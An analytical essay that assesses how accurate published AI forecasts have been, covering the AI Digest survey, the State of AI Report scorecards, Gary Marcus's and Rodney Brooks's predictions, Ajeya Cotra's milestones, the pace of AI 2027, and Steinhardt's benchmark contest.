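The change was largest on FrontierMath, where the outcome was 40.7%. Epoch AI puts the early median around 30% below that and the later median around 10% above it. The 30% must mean percentage points, because o3's score of 24% was already above the early median, which would be 28% if the figure were relative. If the 10% is also in percentage points, the median was roughly 11% before the announcement and 51% after it.

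The best reported score had risen 22 points, from 2% to 24%, within weeks, and the median forecast rose by about 40 points. It was reasonable for the forecast to rise more than the score, because the jump was also evidence that progress might be faster than anyone had thought. A 30-point rise in the median would have matched the outcome.

About half of the ten-point overshoot came from the starting score, which was about five points higher than o3's result in Epoch AI's own tests. The other half came from the later entrants expecting a further rise of 27 points, when the actual rise on Epoch AI's tests was 22. Epoch AI calls this slight over-updating. It could also be chance, because there was only one outcome, and slightly faster progress that year would have made the same forecasts look accurate.

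Its own analyst had more information but made a larger error. In May 2025, the analyst expected the best score to end the year clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was plausible. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so an AI system that could solve most of the graduate problems might score close to 75%. In practice, a problem's level did not predict very well whether AI could solve it, partly because models could sometimes guess the answer from an informal argument.

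The leaderboard shows that people who entered after the o3 announcement had a clear advantage. Jonas Vollmer of AI Futures Project came 10th overall and eighth among these later entrants, so two of the top ten had entered early. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and eighth among the early entrants, so eight of the top 41 had entered early. If both groups had done equally well, that number would have been about 14. Cotra still finished third with forecasts she made on 13 December, about a week before the announcement.

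### How often the 80% intervals were right

Entrants could add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast, and a little over a third of the answers included a usable one.

| Question | Answers | Usable intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
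| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue | 317 | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 317 | 111 | 73.0% |

The average of the seven shares is 77%, close to the 80% that entrants claimed. This is far better than in Carlini's survey, where at most half of the 90% ranges could be right on one question. However, people who chose to give an interval may be better at it than those who didn't. The OSWorld share is also doubtful, because Epoch AI probably calculated it from the old answer of 66.3%, which its appendix still uses.

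All the entrants on a question were forecasting the same event, so the 906 intervals are not 906 independent tests of calibration. Suppose 100 people read the same evidence and all give the same interval, which really does have an 80% chance of containing the answer. They are perfectly calibrated, but the share who are right will be either 100% or zero, and asking another 100 people like them would provide no more evidence about calibration.

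Real entrants disagree more than this, but they still share most of their evidence. If the 111 revenue intervals had been independent, each with an 80% chance of containing the outcome, about 89 would have contained it, give or take four. Only 64 did, which would then be overwhelming evidence of overconfidence. But because entrants share evidence, a single year of exceptional growth could have caused most of the misses. The 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified is equally weak evidence that entrants were too cautious there.

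If the answers had been independent tests, the seven shares should have varied by about 3.5 points around 80%, but they varied by about 11 because the answers moved together. Treating each question as one observation gives a 95% range of about 67% to 87% for the entrants' long-run coverage. That range includes 80%, so the survey is not good evidence that the entrants were overconfident in general, though they may have been moderately overconfident. The true range is probably wider, because a fast year for AI affects several of the questions at once.

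### Who did well

Entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored similarly. The median score on the benchmark questions was 0.023 for the 2030 group and 0.088 for the later group, where higher is better. Epoch AI tested the difference between the average scores and got a p-value of 0.39. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, chance would produce a difference at least this large 39% of the time.

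This doesn't show that the groups are equally good at forecasting. The test accounts for chance in who entered but not in how 2025 turned out. One group consistently gave higher numbers than the other, so faster progress that year could have helped nearly all of its members, and slower progress could have hurt them. The comparison may also predate the correction to the OSWorld answer, which would have favoured people with high forecasts.

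Among the entrants whose places are public, Cotra came third, Vollmer 10th, Wildeford 14th, Thomas Larsen of AI Futures Project 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. All five finished in the top tenth, which suggests that the ranking reflects some skill despite its small number of questions. The evidence would be stronger if the five had been chosen at random, since random entrants would almost never all place that high by chance. Epoch AI picked Cotra and Wildeford as examples of entrants with strong credentials, and AI Futures Project lists only the staff who agreed to show their names. The evidence is stronger if those staff agreed before they knew their results.

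The three AI Futures Project entrants did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than it expected. Each did worst on a benchmark where they overestimated progress: SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for the other two. Cotra's errors were mostly in the opposite direction from the crowd's. She says in Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

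### Does the result point to human-level AI in 2030?

The median entrant expected human-level AI in 2030, and the crowd's benchmark forecasts were about right. AI Futures Project writes that this "would naively indicate" that the world is approximately on track for human-level AI in that year. "Naively" is an important qualification, and the inference seems weak even as a rough guide.

The survey's results are the best argument against treating accurate benchmark forecasts as evidence that the forecasters are also right about when human-level AI will arrive. Entrants who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner. Their scores would therefore be evidence for a later date as much as the other group's would be for an earlier one, and the two conclusions contradict each other.

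A benchmark score is evidence about when human-level AI will arrive only to the extent that people who expect it soon and people who expect it late forecast different scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group forecasts 45% on FrontierMath and the second forecasts 35%, each with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score of 40.7% is then 1.03 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, so it should barely change anyone's mind. Even a score of 60% would have been only 2.4 times as likely under the first forecast.

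The crowd median was also accurate partly by accident, since on FrontierMath it fell between two groups that were both further from the outcome. Entrants may also have been predicting the dates of different events. The survey question covered machines that do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than people, while Epoch AI's description of it covers every task and seems to include physical work.

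Epoch AI draws a different lesson from the revenue result. These entrants were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they expected only half the revenue that the companies reached. This is evidence that AI became commercially important faster than people expected, but it is weaker evidence for any particular date, because customers can pay a great deal for AI that does some valuable tasks well and is still far from doing all of them.

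### The 2026 survey so far

The launch post for the second survey has no crowd medians because the survey was still open. The best public guides to what forecasters expected are Cotra's forecasts and the Manifold markets that copy the survey's questions. Neither is a good substitute for the crowd medians, because Cotra is one unusually successful entrant and Manifold traders can revise their prices all year.

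| Quantity | Start of 2026 | Cotra's median for December | Later standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $131 billion in the autumn, without xAI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 161 in August |
| METR's time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | In June, traders gave 96% to more than 20 hours |

Revenue, counted by each company's own accounting method, has already passed Cotra's median by about a fifth. It is also higher than past growth rates would imply. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and that the two would meet at roughly $43 billion each in August 2026. Two more months at those rates would bring their total to about $116 billion at the end of October. Epoch AI warned that such fast growth often slows as companies get larger, but Anthropic was well ahead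 of this projection at the end of October, with about $81 billion. OpenAI was slightly behind it, with about $50 billion.

The August figure for the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also put the index's growth at 15 points a year. At that rate the index would end the year at about 167, two points below Cotra's forecast, but a strong model released in the autumn could easily close that gap.

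Survey respondents forecast how many months METR's time horizon takes to double. Cotra's figure of 24 hours would mean a doubling roughly every five months. In March, prices on Manifold implied a median of about 3.9 months, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at 4 months and Eli Lifland at 4.5. The traders' 96% probability in June, on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, makes a doubling time much longer than six months unlikely. It gives little indication of which shorter answer will be correct, because the official figure depends on a line fitted through all the year's records.

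In April, traders on Manifold still expected YouGov to find that more Americans see mainly drawbacks in AI than see mainly benefits. Uplift is the hardest quantity to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives estimates of programmers' speedup that range from 1.04 to 1.2 times in METR's study, which METR believes is too low, to an average of 4 times in an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Kokotajlo's own estimate was 2 times. An entrant's error on a question like this could depend more on which measurement the organisers accept than on how useful AI became during the year.

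## The record of yearly lists by named authors

The author of a yearly list chooses what to predict, whereas survey respondents all answer the same questions. Published records range from one correct prediction in twelve to sixteen in seventeen, and much of that difference comes from how safe the predictions were.

### The State of AI Report since 2018

Nathan Benaich and his co-authors have graded 69 predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions of the State of AI Report. The report's accuracy figures, given below, count each partly correct prediction as half a correct one.

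| Report | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 45% |
| **Total** | **33** | **13** | **23** | **69** | **57%** |

Across all years, 48% of the predictions were full hits. The yearly figures vary by about 11 percentage points around their average, which is less than the roughly 15 points that chance alone would produce with so few predictions a year. The weak result for 2025 is therefore little evidence that the authors have become worse at forecasting.

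The authors' own breakdown by topic stops at the 2024 report. The next table adds the ten predictions from 2025.

| Topic | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 18 | 64% |
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 68% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 44% |
| Policy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Media | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
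| Safety | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 63% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 38% |
| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| Tools and talent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The authors conclude that they are better at predicting what technologists will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. The low scores for investment and geopolitics fit this conclusion, but predictions about policy also concern governments, and they score as well as those about research. There are also few predictions in each group. Research and industry together have a full-hit rate of 59%, compared with 32% for hardware, geopolitics and investment. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen, even if the authors had chosen the groups before seeing the results.

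They also say that most of their misses were wrong about timing rather than direction. For example, in their 2023 list they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They graded this a miss and later described it as "overtaken by events". In their 2021 list they predicted that Anthropic would become a third major centre of AGI research. They graded this a miss in 2022, but Anthropic's annualized revenue is now larger than OpenAI's.

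A prediction that comes true late is weaker evidence of insight than it may seem, because most things that could plausibly happen become more likely to have happened as time passes. If an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, a one-year prediction will usually fail, but the event has a 79% chance of happening within seven years. Someone with no special insight would therefore also make many predictions that failed at first and came true later. Some of the failed predictions were also wrong about the direction of change. One 2024 prediction was that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

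### Generous and harsh verdicts

State of AI Report gives a reason for each verdict, but some of the reasons don't support the verdict. In 2021 it predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model it cites missed both conditions, scoring 89.53% against the target of 90.88% with about a fifth of the parameters, but the report recorded a hit. It also recorded a hit for its prediction that AI agents would surpass human performance in large and rich games, though the only reason it gives is that two systems "make progress in this direction".

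Two verdicts on the 2023 predictions are also doubtful. One prediction was that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024. The scorecard cites a song from the previous year and another that reached number 27 in Germany. The other prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The 2024 report changed "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and recorded a hit, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising money for chips. The scorecard discloses this change, but the change breaks the authors' rule against editing predictions after publication.

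One prediction from 2022 was that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", meaning groups that work on making AI do what people intend. The scorecard counts it as a hit and cites Anthropic's funding of up to $4 billion in September 2023, while State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* cites the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May. Either sum is large enough, but the hit depends on whether Anthropic counts as a dedicated alignment organisation, since it also develops AI models commercially.

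Other grades look harsh. The authors predicted that the chip-maker Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation focused on AGI, and gave themselves only a partial because Nvidia invested in several such organisations. They also gave a partial to the 2018 prediction that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would continue to dominate. They began their explanation with "Yes" but added that it wasn't clear how to evaluate the prediction.

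These judgments nearly cancel out. If a grader changed the ImageNet, games and song predictions to partials and the chip company prediction to a miss, but upgraded the Nvidia and deep learning predictions to hits, the record would be 31 hits, 14 partials and 24 misses. Accuracy with half credit for partials would fall from 57% to 55%.

The website's labels also match the original grades where the two can be compared. In its 2024 report, Air Street Capital graded the ten predictions from 2023 as "YES", "NO" or "~", and the website lists the same verdicts as hits, misses and partials. But the website's explanations are slightly more favourable. Air Street Capital wrote on the original slide that films and series had used AI visual effects "largely badly", and the scorecard leaves this out.

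Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the disputed grade on European AI regulation as a "no", but the website now lists it as a partial. The 2024 slide also shows that the authors were already using a middle grade a year earlier, so Mowshowitz probably simplified the verdicts for the 2024 predictions.

The authors say that most of their predictions concern unlikely events and that it would be uninformative to predict that nothing unusual will happen. But at least four of their hits predicted little change: self-driving cars would stay mostly in development, Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, rivals would not weaken Nvidia's position, and global AI governance would make limited progress. Without these four and the deep learning prediction, the full-hit rate falls from 48% to 45%.

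### Gary Marcus's 16 out of 17

Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, or 94%, without saying which one failed. His reasons include that AGI did not arrive, that OpenAI's GPT-5 was underwhelming and still made things up, that AI agents stayed unreliable and that few AI companies besides Nvidia made a profit.

Most of the 17 predictions were already very likely to come true when they were made. Nine predicted that something would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits or light US regulation. Others ruled out a dramatic change within a year, such as AI replacing a tenth of the workforce. If the predictions had an average chance of 94%, 16 correct is the expected result.

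Prices on the prediction-market page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave rough outside estimates for two of the predictions. They implied a 10% chance that Altman would be right about AGI by the end of 2025, and a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four of the ten tasks in a bet between Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus took the likelier side both times, but the second prediction had a real chance of being wrong. Taylor also judged it correct.

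Several other predictions are so vague that almost nothing could have counted against them. In the list for 2025, Marcus wrote that "reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI", and a few well-known mistakes are enough to make that true. Another prediction was that US regulation would stay light and much of the world would increasingly look to Europe for guidance. The second half is debatable, since Europe was introducing its own rules gradually.

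Marcus predicted that agents would be endlessly hyped but unreliable outside narrow uses. The *AI 2027* scenario, which forecast far faster progress than Marcus did, also described agents in 2025 as impressive in theory and unreliable in practice. AI Futures Project graded that description "broadly accurate", adding that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. Since both sides made similar predictions about agents, being correct on this point does little to settle which side is right about the pace of progress.

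Marcus does not say how many of his eight medium- and low-confidence predictions, which were generally riskier, came true. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations of major AI companies began to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. He admitted a similar mistake in his review of his 2024 predictions, calling himself "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding.

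### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, and Marcus agreed on a bet in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks, which are following a new film, understanding a novel, writing accurate short biographies and learning a new video game. Two require expert work, which is writing legal briefs with no invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

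A panel of judges will decide whether each task was technically feasible with roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort. AI can therefore pass a task even if nobody has built a system for it. The two men also made the mathematics task easier. It now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers whose proofs rely mainly on results already in computer-checked libraries.

If Brundage loses, $20,000 of his money goes to a charity Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, $2,000 of his goes to a charity Brundage chooses. Both will donate in any case, so the bet decides who picks the charities. At these stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even, while Marcus needs 9%. The terms therefore show that Brundage was very confident but show little about what Marcus believed, as both men point out.

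The bet is still open. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The mathematics task now looks much easier. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a proof about 15,000 pages long. But Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks. If it can't write the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at all the others, including writing the bug-free code and making the Nobel-calibre discoveries.

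### Marcus's predictions for 2026

Marcus expected to do worse in 2026 because he thought the field had become less predictable. His list is holding up fairly well so far. He ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027 and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. By the bet's standard, AGI has not arrived, though the State of AI Report has since predicted it for 2027. He also wrote that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product". In August Brooks reported that nobody had shown even a laboratory robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, but Brooks had made a similar prediction himself, so he isn't a neutral judge.

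Marcus was right that AI would become an issue in the midterm elections. Opposition to data centres became a major campaign subject, and October debates in Georgia covered candidates' connections to data centre projects.

Marcus's prediction that people would remember 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble looks doubtful. Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, found no clear end to data centre construction. The Nasdaq stock index set a record in October 2026 and had fallen about 12% from it by 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). If that was the start of a collapse, the peak came a year later than Marcus said. But he also wrote that valuations "may go up before they fall", which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute within the year.

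### Rodney Brooks's dates

Brooks's tables contain 36 "no earlier than" dates, ten "by" dates and six entries marked "not in my lifetime", which he counts as not before 2050. In about four-fifths of his forecasts, he is therefore predicting that something will not happen soon.

A NET date can fail only if the event happens before that date. If Brooks writes "NET 2028" and the event happens in 2060 or never, the prediction still counts as accurate. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when they pass. A high success rate on such dates shows that he was right to doubt faster schedules, but not that he knew when things would happen. His BY dates are a better test of his timing, and several have failed.

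In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had expected a conversational agent with long-term memory and no obvious repeated patterns to be in use by 2025, and judged that this had not happened. He did better with his prediction that a "next big thing" after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already under way in 2018. He counts large language models, which became widely accepted as that next big thing in 2023. He admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the technology would be. Some people would object that language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

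The most debatable case is driverless taxis. Brooks wrote that a service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city would not exist before 2032. Waymo seems to have offered one years earlier, which would make him much too pessimistic. He instead created a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted event but depend on hidden human help. He has some evidence that Waymo depends on such help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

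Still, he added the category seven years after making the predictions, and passengers may not care whether a person occasionally advises the car. In August he counted Waymo-style services as driverless when judging a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. Counting them made that prediction more likely to fail.

### Ajeya Cotra's ten milestones

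In her forecasts for 2025, Ajeya Cotra was too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of what she had expected from past experience. For 2026 she added practical tasks, pairing one she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year with a harder one she put at about 20%. The verdicts are the ones she gave in August in Planned Obsolescence.

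| Field | About 80% | Verdict | About 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon like a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
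| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent original game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours. Cotra thought this was not far from how long a child would take. On Slay the Spire 2, agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

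The mathematics milestone has changed most since August. Cotra had called it ambiguous because people doubted that AI could write up its discoveries, even if the mathematics was good. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November didn't settle this, since a mathematician had guided the work. But on 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that solves the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. A top journal could surely publish this result. AI has now met the wording of Cotra's prediction as well as its spirit, unless people did much of the writing.

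Cotra estimated in August that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of completed tasks alone doesn't show this, because her forecasts implied about 3.8 by mid-August and four were completed, if the visual novel and the mathematics paper count. The 3.8 figure assumes that a task has the same chance of being completed in each month that it remains incomplete. Under that assumption, a task with an 80% chance of completion between mid-January and the end of December has a 62% chance of completion by mid-August, and a task with a 20% chance has a 13% chance.

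She may still be right, because AI was improving during the year and she could reasonably have expected it to complete more of the tasks in the autumn. Her estimate also reflects how easily AI passed some milestones, especially in mathematics. She thought progress in logistics and video was only roughly on schedule.

### Measuring the pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a story rather than a list, so AI Futures Project grades it by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted. The group then uses the multiplier to speed up or slow down the rest of the scenario.

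OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its annualized revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Programming scores were well behind. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

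The overall figure for a set of predictions depends on how the results are averaged. AI Futures Project grouped its 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the average used. It summarises this as roughly 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The figures differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had a multiplier of 1 and the other eight had 0.5, the average across predictions would be 0.73. If the other eight formed four categories, the average across categories would be 0.6, because computing power would count for a fifth of the total instead of almost half.

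The project prefers the lower figure because it is most uncertain about how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power. This seems reasonable for a forecast of AI's abilities, but the choice affects the dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence, far beyond human ability in general, during 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, that period moves to late 2027 through mid-2029. At 84% it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, and at 58% from about April 2028 to January 2030. The project's own adjusted estimate is mid-2028 to mid-2030, because it expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

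The result for METR's time horizon at 80% success also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, so the first comparison is a better test of the model, though the second better tests what readers were told.

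The writers judged most of the scenario's descriptive passages to be on schedule, though they admit that one was easy because it was already true at publication. They had expected rivals to be three to nine months behind the leading company and now think the gap was two months at most. Since that grading in early 2026, revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario, which gave the leading company $55 billion in annualized revenue by 2026. Anthropic reached about $81 billion in October by its own accounting method.

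### What public figures predicted

Taylor's collection contains 12 predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025. She judged one correct, one partially correct and ten false to some degree. Nine of the ten overestimated AI. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated how well language models would handle a word puzzle.

Some of the misses were large. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. Others were closer or depended on interpretation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this "False in the relevant sense" because she doesn't consider the number of lines a useful measure, but someone who takes the statement literally might count them.

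Taylor notes that optimists make more of the notable predictions, so the collection doesn't show that people in general overestimate AI. Few people post that nothing remarkable will happen, and fewer repeat such a prediction. Entrants to the AI Digest survey, who all answered the same questions, underestimated revenue and four of the five benchmarks, though they underestimated two of those benchmarks only slightly.

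Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's o-series models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which didn't happen. In November 2026, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. McLau was wrong about the year and the company, but was closer to the truth than people who had dismissed the idea as absurd.

Julian Schrittwieser's prediction, one of those Taylor collected for 2026, has done well. He expected models to be able to work independently for an eight-hour day by the middle of the year, and in June traders were almost certain that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours.

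### Understanding AI's percentages

*17 predictions for AI in 2026* (Lee, 2025), published in the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, contains eight predictions from guests and nine from the newsletter's own writers, each with a probability between 55% and 90%. The probabilities add up to 12.55, so well-calibrated forecasters should expect 12 or 13 predictions to come true. A score of 16, the highest possible, would suggest that they had been too cautious.

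A score of 17 is impossible because two of the predictions deliberately contradict each other. Kai Williams gave a 70% chance that Vibes, Meta's app for AI-generated video, would have more users than OpenAI's Sora in a year, and Lee gave a 65% chance to the opposite. The probabilities add up to 135%, though each is reasonable for its author. Barring a tie, exactly one of the two predictions will be right, so it makes more sense to score Williams and Lee separately than to treat the list as one person's forecasts.

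Lee's prediction that five big technology companies would invest more than $500 billion in 2026 (75%) looks very likely to come true. They had spent $241 billion in 2024 and were on course for over $400 billion in 2025, and Goldman put Big Tech's expected AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Lee also gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both meet their revenue targets for the year, $30 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, and OpenAI is probably on course, since its annualized revenue rose from about $20 billion to about $50 billion. Williams gave a 55% chance that AI would complete 20-hour programming tasks, which now looks much too low.

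These early successes are weak evidence about calibration, because forecasts that something will pass a threshold can come true at any time during the year, before anyone can confirm the forecasts that something will not happen. Three of the list's most confident forecasts, all at 90%, are of the second kind: US economic growth will stay below 3.5%, AI will cause no catastrophe, and major AI companies will stop investing in a standard for connecting models to other software. For the growth forecast, Lee chose to compare the third quarter of 2026 with the third quarter of 2025 because fourth-quarter figures arrive too late.

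### Why the hit rates can't be compared

The last column of this table shows how someone would have done by predicting the opposite of every item. An original prediction that was only partly right counts as a failure.

| Predictions | Correct | Hit rate | Hit rate for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 33 of 69 | 48% | 52% |
| Marcus, high confidence, 2025 | 16 of 17 | 94% | 6% |
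| Taylor's collection, about 2025 | 1 of 12 | 8% | 92% |

Someone who knew nothing about AI could have beaten the State of AI Report by answering "no" 69 times, and could have nearly matched Marcus by answering "no" to everything in Taylor's collection, without showing any skill in either case. Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of every event would get about 94% right on a list of near-certainties and about 50% right on a list of even bets.

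A low hit rate can be consistent with an accurate forecast. Cotra expected only one of her five harder milestones to be reached, so one success in five would match her forecast. The 65% for *AI 2027* is a measure of speed, not a hit rate. Marcus grades his own predictions, as does Benaich's team, while Taylor mostly grades other people's.

To be compared fairly, forecasters must give probabilities for the same events under the same rules. Marcus and Brundage came closer to this than most by agreeing on ten tasks, a deadline and a panel of judges. But their bet will produce only one result, and at 10:1 odds it made sense for Marcus to accept even if he thought Brundage would probably win.

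## The record of expert panels and forecasting platforms

The records of expert panels and forecasting platforms are easier to compare than those of yearly lists. Most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress on benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict AI's progress on four benchmarks. They forecast the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, which Steinhardt's group had built. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from secondary school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the system.

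The forecasters entered through Hypermind, a platform where people can earn money by forecasting accurately. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, so the average payout was about $20 per person per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
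| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU outcomes were both outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The best MATH score had been 6.9% when the contest opened, and the crowd did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly high.

The size of the MATH error depended on the date of one announcement. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline, and the best score before it was about 7%. If Google had waited a day, the crowd's forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. But the crowd's forecast for June 2023 was only 21%, which would still have been far too low.

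The prizes were small, and Hypermind's forms limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who later ran the AI Digest survey, was one of the forecasters. He thought there was a 40% chance that the limit alone had pushed the MMLU result outside his 90% interval, but he didn't think it explained his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. That forecast had no limit on its width, and the score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of what the group forecast for 2026.

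Steinhardt entered the second round himself, basing his forecasts on a one-hour exercise with his research group (*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*). By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had been slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done a little better than he had. The Hypermind forecasters could revise their forecasts for a month after he published his. They did well on MATH, but their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the outcome was still far outside their range.

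He also checked the reasons behind his forecast, which gives more evidence than checking the number alone. He estimated that the MATH score had risen by about 18 points, and attributed 8 of them to training a model on its own correct step-by-step solutions and most of the rest to a larger and better-trained model. He had listed most of these sources of improvement in advance, but had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

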